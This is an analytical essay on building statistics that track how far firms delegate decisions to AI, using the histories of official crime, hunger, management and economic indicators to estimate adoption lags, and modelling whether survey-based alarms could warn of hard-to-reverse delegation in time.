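The Police Chief Magazine's *90 Years of UCR* (2020) recounts how the International Association of Chiefs of Police solved the problem. In 1927 the association used a grant to set up a committee, with J. Edgar Hoover, head of what later became the FBI, among its advisers. The committee studied state codes and police records. It decided to count offences known to the police and chose crimes partly by how likely victims were to report them. It published a manual in 1929 and a first bulletin, covering 400 cities, in January 1930. On 11 June 1930 Congress authorised Hoover's bureau to take over.

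The handover took only five months because the police chiefs had never wanted to keep the system. Before publishing anything, they had suggested that Hoover's bureau run it. The people who would supply the data had also written the definitions, so the government didn't have to persuade them to cooperate.

Moving quickly caused problems, though. The planners assumed that police forces already kept good records, and *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2018), from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, finds that planners since then have sometimes greatly overestimated the quality of those records. In 1931 the bulletins began to carry a notice that the Department of Justice did not vouch for the figures. A closer look at homicides in 1935 showed that many cities had been counting criminals killed by on-duty police officers as murder victims.

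The warnings softened over the decades, and readers came to treat the figures as a complete count of crime rather than an estimate. Some of the simplifications lasted much longer than the warnings. The system counted only the most serious offence in each incident, so a robbery that ended in a killing was recorded only as a murder. The FBI kept that rule in its main system until 2021. If an agency started counting AI decisions by whether a person had formally approved them, because that was easy to count, it might still be doing so long after everyone knew about the lender whose staff approve loans without reading them.

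### Food insecurity

Americans argued about hunger in the early 1980s without an agreed way to count the hungry. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in 1984 that hunger existed but nobody could say how much. The National Research Council's *Food Insecurity and Hunger in the United States* (2006) quotes the task force as regretting that the lack of proof made the debate "unhelpfully heated".

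Two outside groups then built questionnaires. The Food Research and Action Center (FRAC), which campaigns against hunger, sponsored surveys of families with children, and federal statisticians borrowed some of its questions for a health survey in the late 1980s. In 1990, researchers at Cornell University published survey questions based on their interviews with people about going without food.

This borrowing became a programme under a 1990 law that required a ten-year plan for monitoring nutrition. The plan called for a standard measure of food insecurity. Starting in 1992, staff at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed the research, and in January 1994 they held a conference of experts. They also commissioned new analysis of the Cornell and FRAC data. The Census Bureau tested a draft survey in April 1994 and ran the survey a year later as a supplement to the Current Population Survey.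 Christine Olson, one of the Cornell researchers, co-wrote the first report, which came out in September 1997.

The measure has 18 questions (10 for households without children) about problems ranging from worrying that food will run out to a child not eating for a whole day. People who say yes to a severe question have usually said yes to the milder ones, so the number of yes answers roughly indicates how severe a household's food insecurity is. A household with three or more yes answers counts as food insecure. Analysts found that the questions kept nearly the same order of severity across years and types of household.

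Advocates got their measure, but it no longer uses the word "hunger". The 1994 conference decided that food insecurity was the most important thing to measure, although some participants wanted to keep the word because it helped in campaigning. After a review that ended in 2006, USDA removed "hunger" from its categories and changed "food insecurity with hunger" to "very low food security".

In September 2025 the department cancelled the survey and its reports. USDA (2025) called the reports "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" and said the Clinton administration created them to expand food stamps. The survey began under Clinton, but the law behind it dates from his predecessor's term. Cost can't have been the main reason for the cancellation. According to FRAC (2026), the supplement cost $710,000 in 2022 and just over $1 million in 2024, compared with more than $100 billion for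 the food stamp programme.

The timing looked bad because Congress had just cut food stamps. *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* (Douglas, 2026) reports that 4.7 million people had since lost their benefits, and that the experts interviewed knew of no private survey that could replace the official one. Maine passed a law in March 2026 to run its own survey. In late September, campaigners were still asking Congress to bring back the national report, according to *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (Bread for the World, 2026).

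The food questions had passed every technical test, and an expert panel had endorsed the general method, but the questions' link to one side of a political argument still gave a later government a reason to drop them. USDA's complaint about politics could also be made against a delegation question that began with people who fear human disempowerment, even if the Census Bureau had rewritten every word.

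### Management practices

Economists had long suspected that some firms did better because they were better managed, but they had little evidence beyond anecdotes. In 2004 Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues started the World Management Survey to test this. They hired business students to interview managers by phone for about 45 minutes about how their firms set targets and rewarded staff. The students scored each answer from one to five without telling the managers. *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) lists British and American public funders and acknowledges help, but not money, from the consultancy McKinsey.

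The first results came out in 2007, and a Census Bureau version followed four years later. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (Buffington, Foster and colleagues, 2016) describes how the bureau worked with the economists Bloom, Van Reenen and Erik Brynjolfsson. The National Science Foundation paid for the three economists' part. In April 2011 the bureau sent manufacturing plants a 37-question form about 2010. About 37,000 plants replied, a response rate of 78%, partly because answering was compulsory, compared with 10% for the voluntary BTOS supplement on AI.

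The bureau couldn't telephone tens of thousands of managers for 45 minutes each, so it replaced the conversations with a tick-box form. Unusually, it posted the form to each plant rather than to the company's head office, which might not know how the plant worked. Later analysis supported this choice, finding that about half of the variation in management practices was between plants belonging to the same firm. The BTOS, by contrast, accepts one answer for all of a company's domestic operations.

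Other countries soon copied the survey, including Germany, Japan and Mexico, but its future in the United States is not assured. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Survey* says it will be repeated about every five years, "pending funding".

### Measures that stayed private or left the government

Federal data on the coronavirus were so poor in March 2020 that two journalists at *The Atlantic* emailed health officials in every state for their figures. They and a data scientist who was doing the same thing founded the COVID Tracking Project, which eventually involved about 500 volunteers. For much of the next year, newspapers and researchers relied on it for daily counts of tests, cases and deaths.

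No agency adopted the COVID Tracking Project, and its founders didn't want one to. Erin Kissane, the project's managing editor, recalls in the CJR's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone* that she hoped every day that the CDC would "put us out of business". The project closed in March 2021, after exactly a year. Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021) lists the federal data that led the founders to stop, such as hospital admissions and county-level testing.

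The improvement didn't last. Johns Hopkins University ran its own tracker until 2023, and the World Economic Forum's *The world's leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023) cites shrinking official data as one reason for the closure. American states and counties had begun to publish less in 2021, the year the volunteers stopped their work. Both trackers were private, but they mostly compiled numbers collected by public health departments, and neither could have replaced the official data.

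The index of leading economic indicators moved from government to a private organisation. In 1937 the Treasury asked the NBER which statistics would give the first sign that a recession was ending, and the NBER published a list in 1938. The Census Bureau began issuing the indicators monthly in 1961, and its chief economic statistician, Julius Shiskin, was their main champion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later took them over, but in 1995 it handed them to the Conference Board, a business research organisation, because it wanted its own staff to work on national income.

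That handover went smoothly because the Conference Board wanted the index and could afford to run it. It mostly had to combine existing series, such as building permits and unemployment benefit claims. Taking over the food security survey would have required interviewing tens of thousands of households.

A third private measure is influential but has never been official. Around 2011 Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis released an index of economic policy uncertainty. It counts newspaper articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and some aspect of policy, such as Congress or the deficit, and divides the count by the total number of articles the paper published that month. Assistants read about 12,000 articles to check the computer's selection. Central banks cite the index, and the St. Louis Fed distributes it through its database.

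A statistical agency would add little by taking over the newspaper-based uncertainty index, since anyone who pays for an archive can read the newspapers and the index requires no survey responses. But Bloom and Davis, who both worked on the Census Bureau's management survey, did get a section on uncertainty added to its 2015 edition.

### How long adoption took

| Measure | Who built it | First published | First official version | Lag | What led to adoption |
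|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime reports | Police chiefs' association | January 1930 | June 1930 | 5 months | The chiefs asked the government to take over |
| Management practices | University economists | 2007 | April 2011 | 4 years | Partnership with Census Bureau economists |
| Food insecurity | Cornell and FRAC | 1990 | April 1995 | 5 years | A 1990 law on nutrition monitoring |
| National income | NBER | 1921 | January 1934 | 13 years | A Senate resolution in the Depression |
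| Leading indicators | NBER | 1938 | 1961 | 23 years | A champion at the Census Bureau |
| Coronavirus counts | Journalists and volunteers | March 2020 | None | – | Government built its own |
| Policy uncertainty | University economists | About 2011 | None | 15 years so far | – |

The median lag among the five adopted measures is five years, but this leaves out the time their builders spent before publishing anything. Counted from the start of that work, the lags are 3 years for crime (begun in 1927), 7 for management (2004), 11 for food (about 1984), 14 for national income (1920) and 24 for the leading indicators (1937), with a median of 11. Counting from the start of the work seems fairer for delegation, because nobody yet has a repeated measure ready to hand over.

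The end date is debatable too. The food survey went out in April 1995, but its first report wasn't published until September 1997. For national income, using the Senate's 1932 request for figures as the end date would shorten the lag by two years.

### A crisis, a sponsor or a finished questionnaire

Crises seem better at getting outsiders to start counting than at getting governments to take over the count. A crisis is the obvious explanation for official national income statistics, and it may have helped with crime statistics, since the 1920s brought Prohibition and famous gangsters. But the recession that drew attention to hunger ended more than a decade before the food survey began. The management survey came soon after the 2008 financial crisis, but Buffington and colleagues trace it to academic research on management and productivity. The pandemic, the biggest emergency on the list,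 led the government to improve its own data rather than adopt the volunteers' system. Crises can also speed up an agency's own work, as the pandemic did with the Pulse surveys.

The case for a finished method is stronger, because twice the government wanted a number and couldn't produce it until someone had worked out a method. Congress asked for crime statistics in 1870 and got them in 1930, a few months after the police chiefs finished their manual. Reagan's task force wanted a count of the hungry in 1984, but the government produced one only after Cornell and FRAC had worked out what to ask. Kuznets had a decade of NBER estimates to build on. A good method doesn't guarantee adoption, though, since the policy uncertainty index has had one for years without becoming an official statistic.

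Every adopted measure also had a sponsor inside government, whether a senator, a de facto police chief or an economist at the Census Bureau. That is to be expected, since no agency adopts a measure unless somebody there agrees to it. The sponsors' motives are more informative. La Follette wanted to increase federal spending, and the Census Bureau's economists were trying to explain why some plants were more productive than others. The sponsors had their own uses for the numbers, which were not always the ones the measures' builders had in mind. A banking regulator could be a sponsor of this kind for statistics on AI delegation.

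The bureau's first questions about AI fit this pattern. According to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025), the bureau's economists wrote them for a 2018 survey with Brynjolfsson, who had already worked on the management survey, and Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto. The bureau found its partners with the help of a meeting of economists interested in technology, held at their profession's annual conference. Two other outside economists helped with questions on automation the following year. The bureau's researchers wanted to study technology and found outsiders who knew how to ask about it. No emergency prompted the work, and the account mentions no campaign for it.

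They also explain that a proposed question has to suit the bureau's mission, fit the survey that would include it, and yield information that justifies the burden on respondents. A delegation question could fit one survey but not another, so the choice of survey may matter nearly as much as the wording.

### The measures nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about measures that became famous, and a failed index usually leaves behind only an unread report. The cases therefore overstate how often new indicators succeed.

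Hunger is a rare case in which we can also see unofficial studies that did not become official. FRAC lists fifteen studies of hunger and emergency food from 1982 to 1984. Two came from federal agencies and the other thirteen from mayors, churches, charities and academics. None of the thirteen became the official measure. Adding the Cornell and FRAC questionnaires, which did feed into it, makes fifteen unofficial efforts, of which two, or 13%, succeeded. That figure is very rough, since many of the thirteen were one-off reports never meant to start a series, and FRAC calls its list a selection. But it is much lower than the 100% one gets from counting Cornell and FRAC alone.

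The lags have the same problem. The national income lag starts in 1921 because the NBER's estimates led to the official ones. But Rockoff mentions that George Tucker and Ezra Seaman estimated national income before the Civil War, largely to compare the free states with the slave states. Tucker published a revised version in 1855. If the lag started with that version, it would be 79 years.

Leaving out measures that have not yet been adopted also makes the typical lag look shorter. If the policy uncertainty index is included with a lag of at least fifteen years, the median of the six lags rises from five years to nine. The index may never have been meant for official adoption, in which case it should be left out, but almost all campaigns for a delegation question do want an agency to adopt it.

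Official surveys can also end and be forgotten. Between 1993 and 2000, the Census Bureau ran three rounds of a National Employer Survey with an outside research centre, and economists used it to study what happened when firms gave workers more power to make decisions. Canada ran a larger workplace survey from 1999 to 2006 that followed the same employers over time and also interviewed their employees. Both surveys came closer to measuring delegation than most of the famous cases do, but Buffington and colleagues give them only a few paragraphs of background.

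The food survey shows that an agency can adopt a measure without a crisis. The crime and hunger cases also make it plausible that a tested method helps, because each includes a long period without one. But these histories aren't enough to estimate how likely a new index is to become official. That would require listing every index launched in a given year, such as 1990, including the unremarkable ones, and finding out what happened to them.

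### Which precedents resemble delegation

Delegation is a contested concept that respondents don't already record. A lender, for example, has no file of loans that its staff approved without reading. Most of the list is therefore no guide to timing. The police chiefs counted offences that police forces were at least supposed to write down, Kuznets could build on other people's statistics, and the newspapers used for the uncertainty index were already in archives.

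Food insecurity, like delegation, is a contested concept. People disagreed about what hunger was, and some suspected that whoever defined it would choose the definition that suited their politics. The researchers avoided this dispute by asking about particular experiences, such as skipping a meal for lack of money, and classifying the answers afterwards. A delegation survey could use a similar scale, so that respondents wouldn't need to decide what counts as delegation. Ordered from less to more delegation, its questions might cover whether AI recommended any of the firm's decisions last month, whether staff approved recommendations in batches, whether any took effect before a person saw them, and whether the firm could still have made the decisions if the system had failed.

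At half a minute per question, however, a ladder of 18 questions would take nine of the ten minutes that the Census Bureau allows for a BTOS supplement. Researchers would also have to check that the rungs come in the same order for different kinds of firm. A wholesaler might let software send orders without review but be able to replace it in a day, while a hospital that reviewed everything the software did might be unable to function without it.

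The comparison is weakest on how much the respondent knows. A parent knows whether her children missed a meal, but the person filling in a lender's form would often be guessing what the loan officers do.

Here the management survey is the better precedent, since it asks one person to describe how an organisation behaves. The World Management Survey tested its method by having a second interviewer call a second plant manager at 222 of the firms in the same year. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between plants, but these were 45-minute conversations with trained interviewers about things managers deal with every day. Tick-box questions about whether anybody reads an AI's recommendations would probably produce less agreement.

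The survey's own questions have also moved closer to AI delegation. They first covered how plants used data to make decisions, later added predictive analytics, and included AI in the 2021 edition. Bloom, one of the survey's original designers, is still measuring AI as a co-author of the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Of all the precedents, this one offers the most that a delegation survey could reuse, including a form that already has questions about where decisions are made and a way of getting it to plants.

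Delegation also changes faster than management does. Dinlersoz and colleagues give a cautionary example from supermarkets. The Census Bureau added a question on self-checkout lanes to its 2017 economic census, expecting them to spread everywhere. Amazon then opened shops with no checkouts, and some chains removed their self-checkout lanes. A question about whether staff approve an AI's recommendations could become outdated in the same way if a second AI was approving them by the time the question reached the form.

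## Early warning: whether the number would arrive in time

A warning about delegation is useful if somebody publishes it, the people who could respond believe it, and they act before the change becomes very hard to reverse. A lender that handed its loan decisions to AI last month can take them back because its loan officers still work there. Five years later, it might have to recruit and train a whole department while its competitors operate without one.

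For the warning to arrive in time, this has to hold:

start-up time + wait for the next reading + publication lag + response time < time to costly reversal

Every term is measured from when the share of firms that delegate crosses an alarm level chosen beforehand. Start-up time is how long the survey still needs before it can take a reading, so it is zero for a survey already running. Response time is how long a regulator or legislature takes to change what firms do after seeing the figure. The lead time is the time to costly reversal minus the first three terms, and it must be longer than the response time.

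### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 2% of firms let AI make a class of decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, at month 0, and that the odds double every nine months. The odds are the share of firms that delegate divided by the share that don't, so they start at 2/98. Doubling the odds instead of the share keeps the share below 100% and produces the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow. Suppose also that the alarm goes off when 10% of firms delegate, and that delegation becomes very hard to reverse at 40%.

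A share of 10% means odds of 1/9, which is 5.4 times the starting odds. Reaching it takes 2.4 doublings, or 22 months. A share of 40% means odds of 2/3, and reaching it takes five doublings, or 45 months.

An official survey takes its first reading at month 18, repeats it every year and publishes each result four months later. The first reading is 7.5%, too low to raise an alarm. The second, at month 30, is 17%, and the agency publishes it at month 34, with about 11 months left. A private index that takes quarterly readings and publishes them a month later would show at month 24 that the alarm threshold had been crossed. That result would come out at month 25, with about 20 months left.

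| Odds double every | Share reaches 10% | Share reaches 40% | Yearly official survey | Quarterly private index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Month 12 | Month 25 | Alarm at month 22, about 3 months left | Alarm at month 16, about 9 months left |
| 9 months | Month 22 | Month 45 | Alarm at month 34, about 11 months left | Alarm at month 25, about 20 months left |
| 18 months | Month 44 | Month 90 | Alarm at month 58, about 32 months left | Alarm at month 46, about 44 months left |

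The private index reports the crossing six to twelve months before the official survey, but the exact gap depends mostly on chance. In the slowest case, the official survey shows 9.3% at month 42, and the next survey is a year later. Once both are running, the index would report a crossing seven and a half months earlier on average, however fast delegation was growing.

That advantage comes from frequent readings, which an agency can also take. If the Census Bureau already had a delegation question in the core of BTOS, where results come out within days, the alarm in the nine-month case would come by about month 23, slightly before the private index's. Starting the yearly survey a year earlier, at month 6, would not bring the alarm forward, because the readings would still fall at months 18 and 30.

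Lowering the alarm level helps more than switching from the survey to the index. If the alarm were set at 5%, the official survey's first reading would trigger it. The agency would publish that reading at month 22, with 23 months left.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that people believe the first alarming figure. If legislators wait for a second figure to confirm it, they get one from the private index at month 28 but not from the official survey until month 46, a month too late. If the odds double every five months, the first alarming official figure is also the survey's first reading, so nobody could tell whether 20% of firms had started delegating recently or had been doing it for years.

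Delegation might also grow in jumps. If one software company serves 15% of lenders and an update makes its system decide loans automatically unless a lender objects, the share of lenders delegating these decisions could go from 5% to 20% overnight. No survey would give much warning of that, though the software company could.

Responding can then take weeks or years. In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new trading halts five weeks later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A response as slow as the EU's would arrive in time in only one of the table's six cases, the private index with 18-month doubling. Gradual delegation seems more likely to get a slow response, since it may never produce an event as sudden as the May 2010 crash.

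These figures suggest that the choice of route matters most if the odds double every six to 11 months. In the worst case, the yearly survey takes 16 months to report a crossing and the quarterly index takes four. The odds must double about 2.6 times for the share to rise from 10% to 40%. If a response takes a year, the survey is sure to be in time only if each doubling takes at least 11 months, and the index only if it takes at least six. If delegation grows more slowly than this range, either will do, and if it grows much faster, neither can be relied on.

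### Noise

A survey of 1,000 firms finds that 5% delegate, and the next survey, of another 1,000, finds 7%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) = 0.0106,

or about 1.06 percentage points. The 2-point rise is 1.88 times that, just short of the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. With 10,000 firms in each survey, the standard error falls to 0.34 points and the same rise is nearly six times as large, so it is almost certainly real.

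Frequent readings also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the true share stays at 8.5%. A random sample of 1,000 firms has about a 4.5% chance of showing 10% or more, so a quarterly index that draws a new sample each time would have about a one-in-six chance of at least one false alarm a year. Its makers could require two high readings in a row, but this would delay a real warning by three months.

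Official surveys have much larger samples, but they are noisier than the number of replies suggests. BTOS gets about 19,500 replies a fortnight. Its adoption figure moved by 1.4 points in early 2026, which chance would hardly ever cause in a simple random sample of that size. The extra noise probably arises partly because the survey weights some replies more heavily than others.

Figures for single sectors are less reliable still. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors of the BTOS sector figures at about 1 to 3 points. For a change between two readings to be statistically significant at the 5% level, it would have to be at least 2.8 points if each reading had a standard error of 1 point, and 8.3 points if each had a standard error of 3. In the second case, the delegation rate in finance could double from 5% to 10% without the change being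 statistically significant.

### False alarms from heavy users

A larger sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. If firms that delegate are three times as likely as others to be sampled, the odds of delegation in the sample are three times the true odds. A true share of 5% then appears as 13.6%, well above the alarm level. In the nine-month case, a quarterly index with this bias would trigger the alarm at month 10, when the true share was only about 4%.

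An early alarm can do harm. If delegation levelled off at 5%, the alarm would never stop, and people would learn to ignore it. The tilt can also change. If an influx of technology firms raised it from two to three, the published figure would climb from 9.5% to 13.6% while the true share stayed at 5%.

When Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) put AI adoption at 50.4%, the government's estimate was 18.9%. A 50% warning threshold would have been reached in Ramp's series but still been years away in the government's. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are "high-growth and tech-forward", and argues that this makes them a guide to where other businesses are going. That defence is reasonable if other businesses do follow, but an index of Ramp's own customers can't show whether they do.

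A constant sampling bias distorts the growth rate less than the level. If the odds in the sample are always three times the true odds, both double in the same time. A private index with a poor sample could still be good evidence of how fast delegation was growing, even if nobody should compare its level with an alarm threshold.

Sharma and colleagues have already run into a version of this problem. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in the conversations that users had rated, but the researchers could not establish why. AI might have been affecting people more, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

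### Missed alarms and changing definitions

Tilt in the other direction delays the alarm. If firms that delegate answer half as often as others, the published share crosses the alarm level one doubling period late. In the nine-month case, the official alarm then comes in month 46, after reversal has become very costly. The private index would still report at month 34, with 11 months left.

A change in a survey question's wording can completely hide a rise in delegation. Suppose the true share of firms that delegate goes from 8% to 12% between two readings, but the new question identifies only two thirds of them. The agency publishes 8% both times. If it warns readers about the break, as a good agency would, they know not to trust the comparison, but they still don't know about the rise. A yearly survey that changed its wording at month 30 could not publish a comparable second reading until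 month 46.

A quarterly survey by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, shows how unstable a private measure can be. It asks leaders of American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue whether they have deployed AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the share that had done so rose from 11% to 42% in six months, and called this "hyper-growth". The share was 26% one quarter later, according to KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), and 54% the quarter after that, according to its *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). An alarm set at 40% would have gone off, stopped and gone off again within six months.

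The samples were small (130 respondents in each of the first two surveys mentioned here), but chance alone would produce a change as large as the drop from 42% to 26% in only about one in 170 pairs of random samples that size. KPMG attributes the drop to leaders adopting stricter ideas of what counts as an agent. It also wrote that the lower figure did not reflect what it was seeing among leading companies, although it had not expressed similar doubts about the sudden rise.

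The definition still seems unsettled. KPMG describes its 62% figure for the third quarter of 2026 in one place as the share of companies that have deployed agents and in another as the share "building, testing, or deploying" them. A company testing an agent may not have delegated anything to it.

### Asking firms what they expect

A survey might give earlier warning by asking firms whether they expect to delegate within six months. If firms in the nine-month case predicted this perfectly, the expected share would reach 10% at month 16 instead of month 22. The official survey would detect this at month 18 and publish it at month 22, leaving 23 months instead of 11. The private index would show it six months earlier than it otherwise would.

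BTOS has asked a similar question about AI use since 2023, so there is some evidence on how well firms predict it. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then close to their expectations. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's website summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average error at under 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

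In the nine-month case, an error of 2 percentage points around the 10% alarm level would make the alarm about three months early or late. A six-month forecast with that error would still be useful. But at the start, when the true share is 2%, an error of 2 points is as large as the share itself.

Firms' early predictions would probably have caused a false alarm. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the paper's figures as reported by the technology news site TechInformed. Predictions were closer by the fourth quarter of 2025, when just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did. Firms in professional services and in finance, where one would look for lenders that delegate to AI, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

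Firms' expectations also changed before at least one change in the pace of AI adoption. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI started to rise faster in August 2024, while current use stayed on its old trend until it sped up at the beginning of 2025. Anyone who had recognised the change in expectations at the time would have had about five months' warning.

More recent figures are mixed. In the winter supplement, Bonney and colleagues reported that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and measured adoption averaged about 21% from mid-May to late July 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the expected share never exceeded 23% between December and May. Six months after the last of those surveys, Kent Applied reported use at 25.0%. Firms may therefore be underestimating again, though Highfill and Samuels think it will take a longer series to tell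 whether firms' predictions are improving.

Delegation would be harder to predict than adoption. A firm that expects to use AI has often set aside a budget or chosen a supplier. A wholesaler could also say that it plans to let software place its orders. But the lender whose staff approve every AI recommendation without reading the files probably never planned that. The staff read the files at first, found that the AI was usually right, and gradually stopped reading them. A survey question about expectations would therefore give earlier warning of formal delegation than of delegation that nobody decides on.

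Knowing what firms intend may not show what will happen to them either. Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016–18 with later changes in their industries. In industries where more firms had wanted to automate employees' tasks, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. The industry data are coarse, so this is weak evidence that automation had no effect. But it suggests that even after an official warning about planned delegation, people could still disagree a good deal about the consequences.

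### How fast delegation might grow

Nobody appears to have published a series showing what share of firms delegate any class of decisions to AI, so the doubling time has to be estimated from related measures.

| Measure | Period | Change | Odds double in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to produce goods or services, Goldschlag | Start of 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% | About 16½ months |
| AI used in any business function, Kent Applied | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | About 16½ months |
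| Businesses on Ramp paying for AI, Ramp | September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% to 55.9% | About 17 months |
| Large companies with AI agents, KPMG | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 42% to 62% | About 10 months |
| Anthropic research and development that Claude "leads", Pistillo and colleagues | From February 2026 | Under 1% to 26% | Two months at most |

The odds double in about the same time in the first three rows, which is surprising because the rows come from two official questions and a private payment record, and their levels are very different. Estimates from short periods are less dependable. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* reports a rise from 3.7% to 5.4% between September 2023 and February 2024, which would mean doubling in nine or ten months, but growth then slowed.

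A doubling time of 17 months is fast by historical standards. Goldschlag's figures imply that the odds for electric power in American factories took nearly six years to double between 1909 and 1929, and that the odds for computers at work took about eight years between 1984 and 1997. At either pace, a survey every few years would have given ample warning.

Delegation could grow faster than adoption because many firms already have the software and need only change a setting. Falling prices also favor faster growth in delegation. Ramp reports that the average price its customers paid for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, per unit of text processed, fell by about a quarter in the month to late October 2026. KPMG's figures on agents also suggest faster growth, but the doubling time depends heavily on the starting point. It is about five months instead of ten when measured from the 11% of early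 2025.

Yet many large companies are adding human checks as they deploy agents. KPMG found in early 2026 that 63% required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year before. By September, 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone. Some of the increase in validation may reflect more companies having agents to check, and staff who are required to validate outputs could still approve them all unread. Still, these figures don't suggest that big companies are rushing to give up formal authority.

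Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for delegation in the timing of AI use. Agents that work without people should do as much work on Sundays as on other days, so Sunday should account for a seventh of the week's use, or 14.3%. Among businesses on Ramp, Sunday's share of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

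This is good evidence against the idea that businesses run large numbers of agents to write software around the clock. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because a lender's AI is busiest when customers apply for loans, and a wholesaler's AI is busiest when shops place orders. Both could make every decision without a person and still do little on Sundays. Sunday use could also have grown while its share fell, and it did if total use rose by more than 56% over those nine months. Total token volume among the Ramp businesses that track it grew by 37% in a single month this autumn. The timing of a request also doesn't show whether anybody read the answer.

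For ordinary firms, the 18-month case is closest to the evidence on adoption, and the nine-month case is plausible if delegation follows agents. Doubling every five months seems too fast for lenders and wholesalers as a whole, but nobody has the data to rule it out. Change could be faster at the frontier AI companies. Claude's share of leading work there measures who does the work more than who decides, but if decisions shifted to AI at the same speed, AI's share of them could go from 2% to 40% in ten months. The entire change might happen between two yearly surveys.

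### Choosing the threshold

The 10% and 40% in the example are arbitrary, and there are no obvious better numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) includes the search for tipping points, beyond which human influence is badly compromised, in its list of research still needed on gradual disempowerment. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes a theoretical threshold at which control shifts away from human institutions, and suggests measures such as the share of actions that AI starts and how often people override them. Experience has not yet shown what level of either measure is dangerous.

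Economists can test recession indicators against past recessions. The Sahm rule, for example, signals an American recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Claudia Sahm chose that threshold because it had worked in past recessions. Even so, the rule signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, and the economy kept growing. A threshold for AI delegation can't be tested this way because no economy has lost human control to AI, and if such a loss were permanent, the first case would come too late to learn from.

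A threshold based on how long it would take to reverse the delegation is easier to defend, because somebody could estimate that time. For example, an industry with 20,000 loan officers might be able to train 1,000 extra people a year. If lenders hand 10% of the work to AI and the officers who did it leave the trade, replacing them takes two years. At 40%, it takes eight. This gives the alarm a practical meaning, but the time rises steadily with no sudden jump, so somebody still has to decide how many years are too many.

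That decision is partly about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, and acknowledges that placing a society on it requires judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A single national share has the same difficulty. If 10% of lenders delegate, they might be scattered across the country, so that anyone refused by an AI could try a bank with human loan officers. But the same 10% might be every lender that serves poor neighbourhoods, in which case the people affected would have nobody to appeal to.

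The more drastic the response to crossing a threshold, the stronger the case for that threshold has to be. If 5% only triggers a closer study of a few dozen lenders, a false alarm wastes a little money, so a rough guess is good enough. If 10% triggers a ban on automated lending, the banks will reasonably ask for evidence that 10% is dangerous, and at present nobody could give them any. An intermediate response would be to require lenders above the alarm level to keep enough trained staff to resume making the decisions themselves. That would cost the lenders something, but it would lengthen the time before reversal becomes costly, which could be worth more than a faster survey.

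Whatever the alarm level, it would help to choose both it and the response before the figures arrive. KPMG could explain away an inconvenient reading because nobody had agreed in advance what a fall or a rise would mean. If a regulator waited until 17% of lenders were delegating before discussing whether 10% had been the right alarm level, it would use up its lead time on that discussion.

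## The arguments for lobbying first and for building first

The case for lobbying statistical agencies first rests on five premises:

1. A measured trend in delegation would change somebody's decision.
2. An official figure would change it more than a private one.
3. The official figure can arrive in time.
4. Advocates' effort makes an agency likelier to adopt the question.
5. The same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

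If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and the premises were independent, the whole argument would have only a 17% chance. That estimate is too low, since most of the premises can be partly true, but it shows why a series of plausible claims isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

### Who would use the number

A statistic is worth paying for if some possible result would change what somebody does. The most likely users of statistics on AI delegation need quite different figures.

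| User | Decision the figure might change | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Whether to make lenders keep enough trained staff to take decisions back | The national share of lenders that delegate, over several years |
| Bank regulator | Which lenders to inspect this year | Rates by size and type of lender |
| Insurer | Whether to cover losses from decisions that no person approved | How many clients rely on the same software |
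| AI laboratory | Whether its agents ask for approval by default | How often customers switch approval off |
| Researcher | Which industry to study closely | Differences in growth between industries |

A single national share would help the legislator but few of the others. Suppose an insurer covers 200 lenders. If their AI systems make unrelated mistakes, claims arrive a few at a time, but if 60 lenders use the same system, one faulty update could produce 60 claims in a week. The insurer therefore needs to know how many lenders use the same system. The laboratory can already find the number it needs in its own logs.

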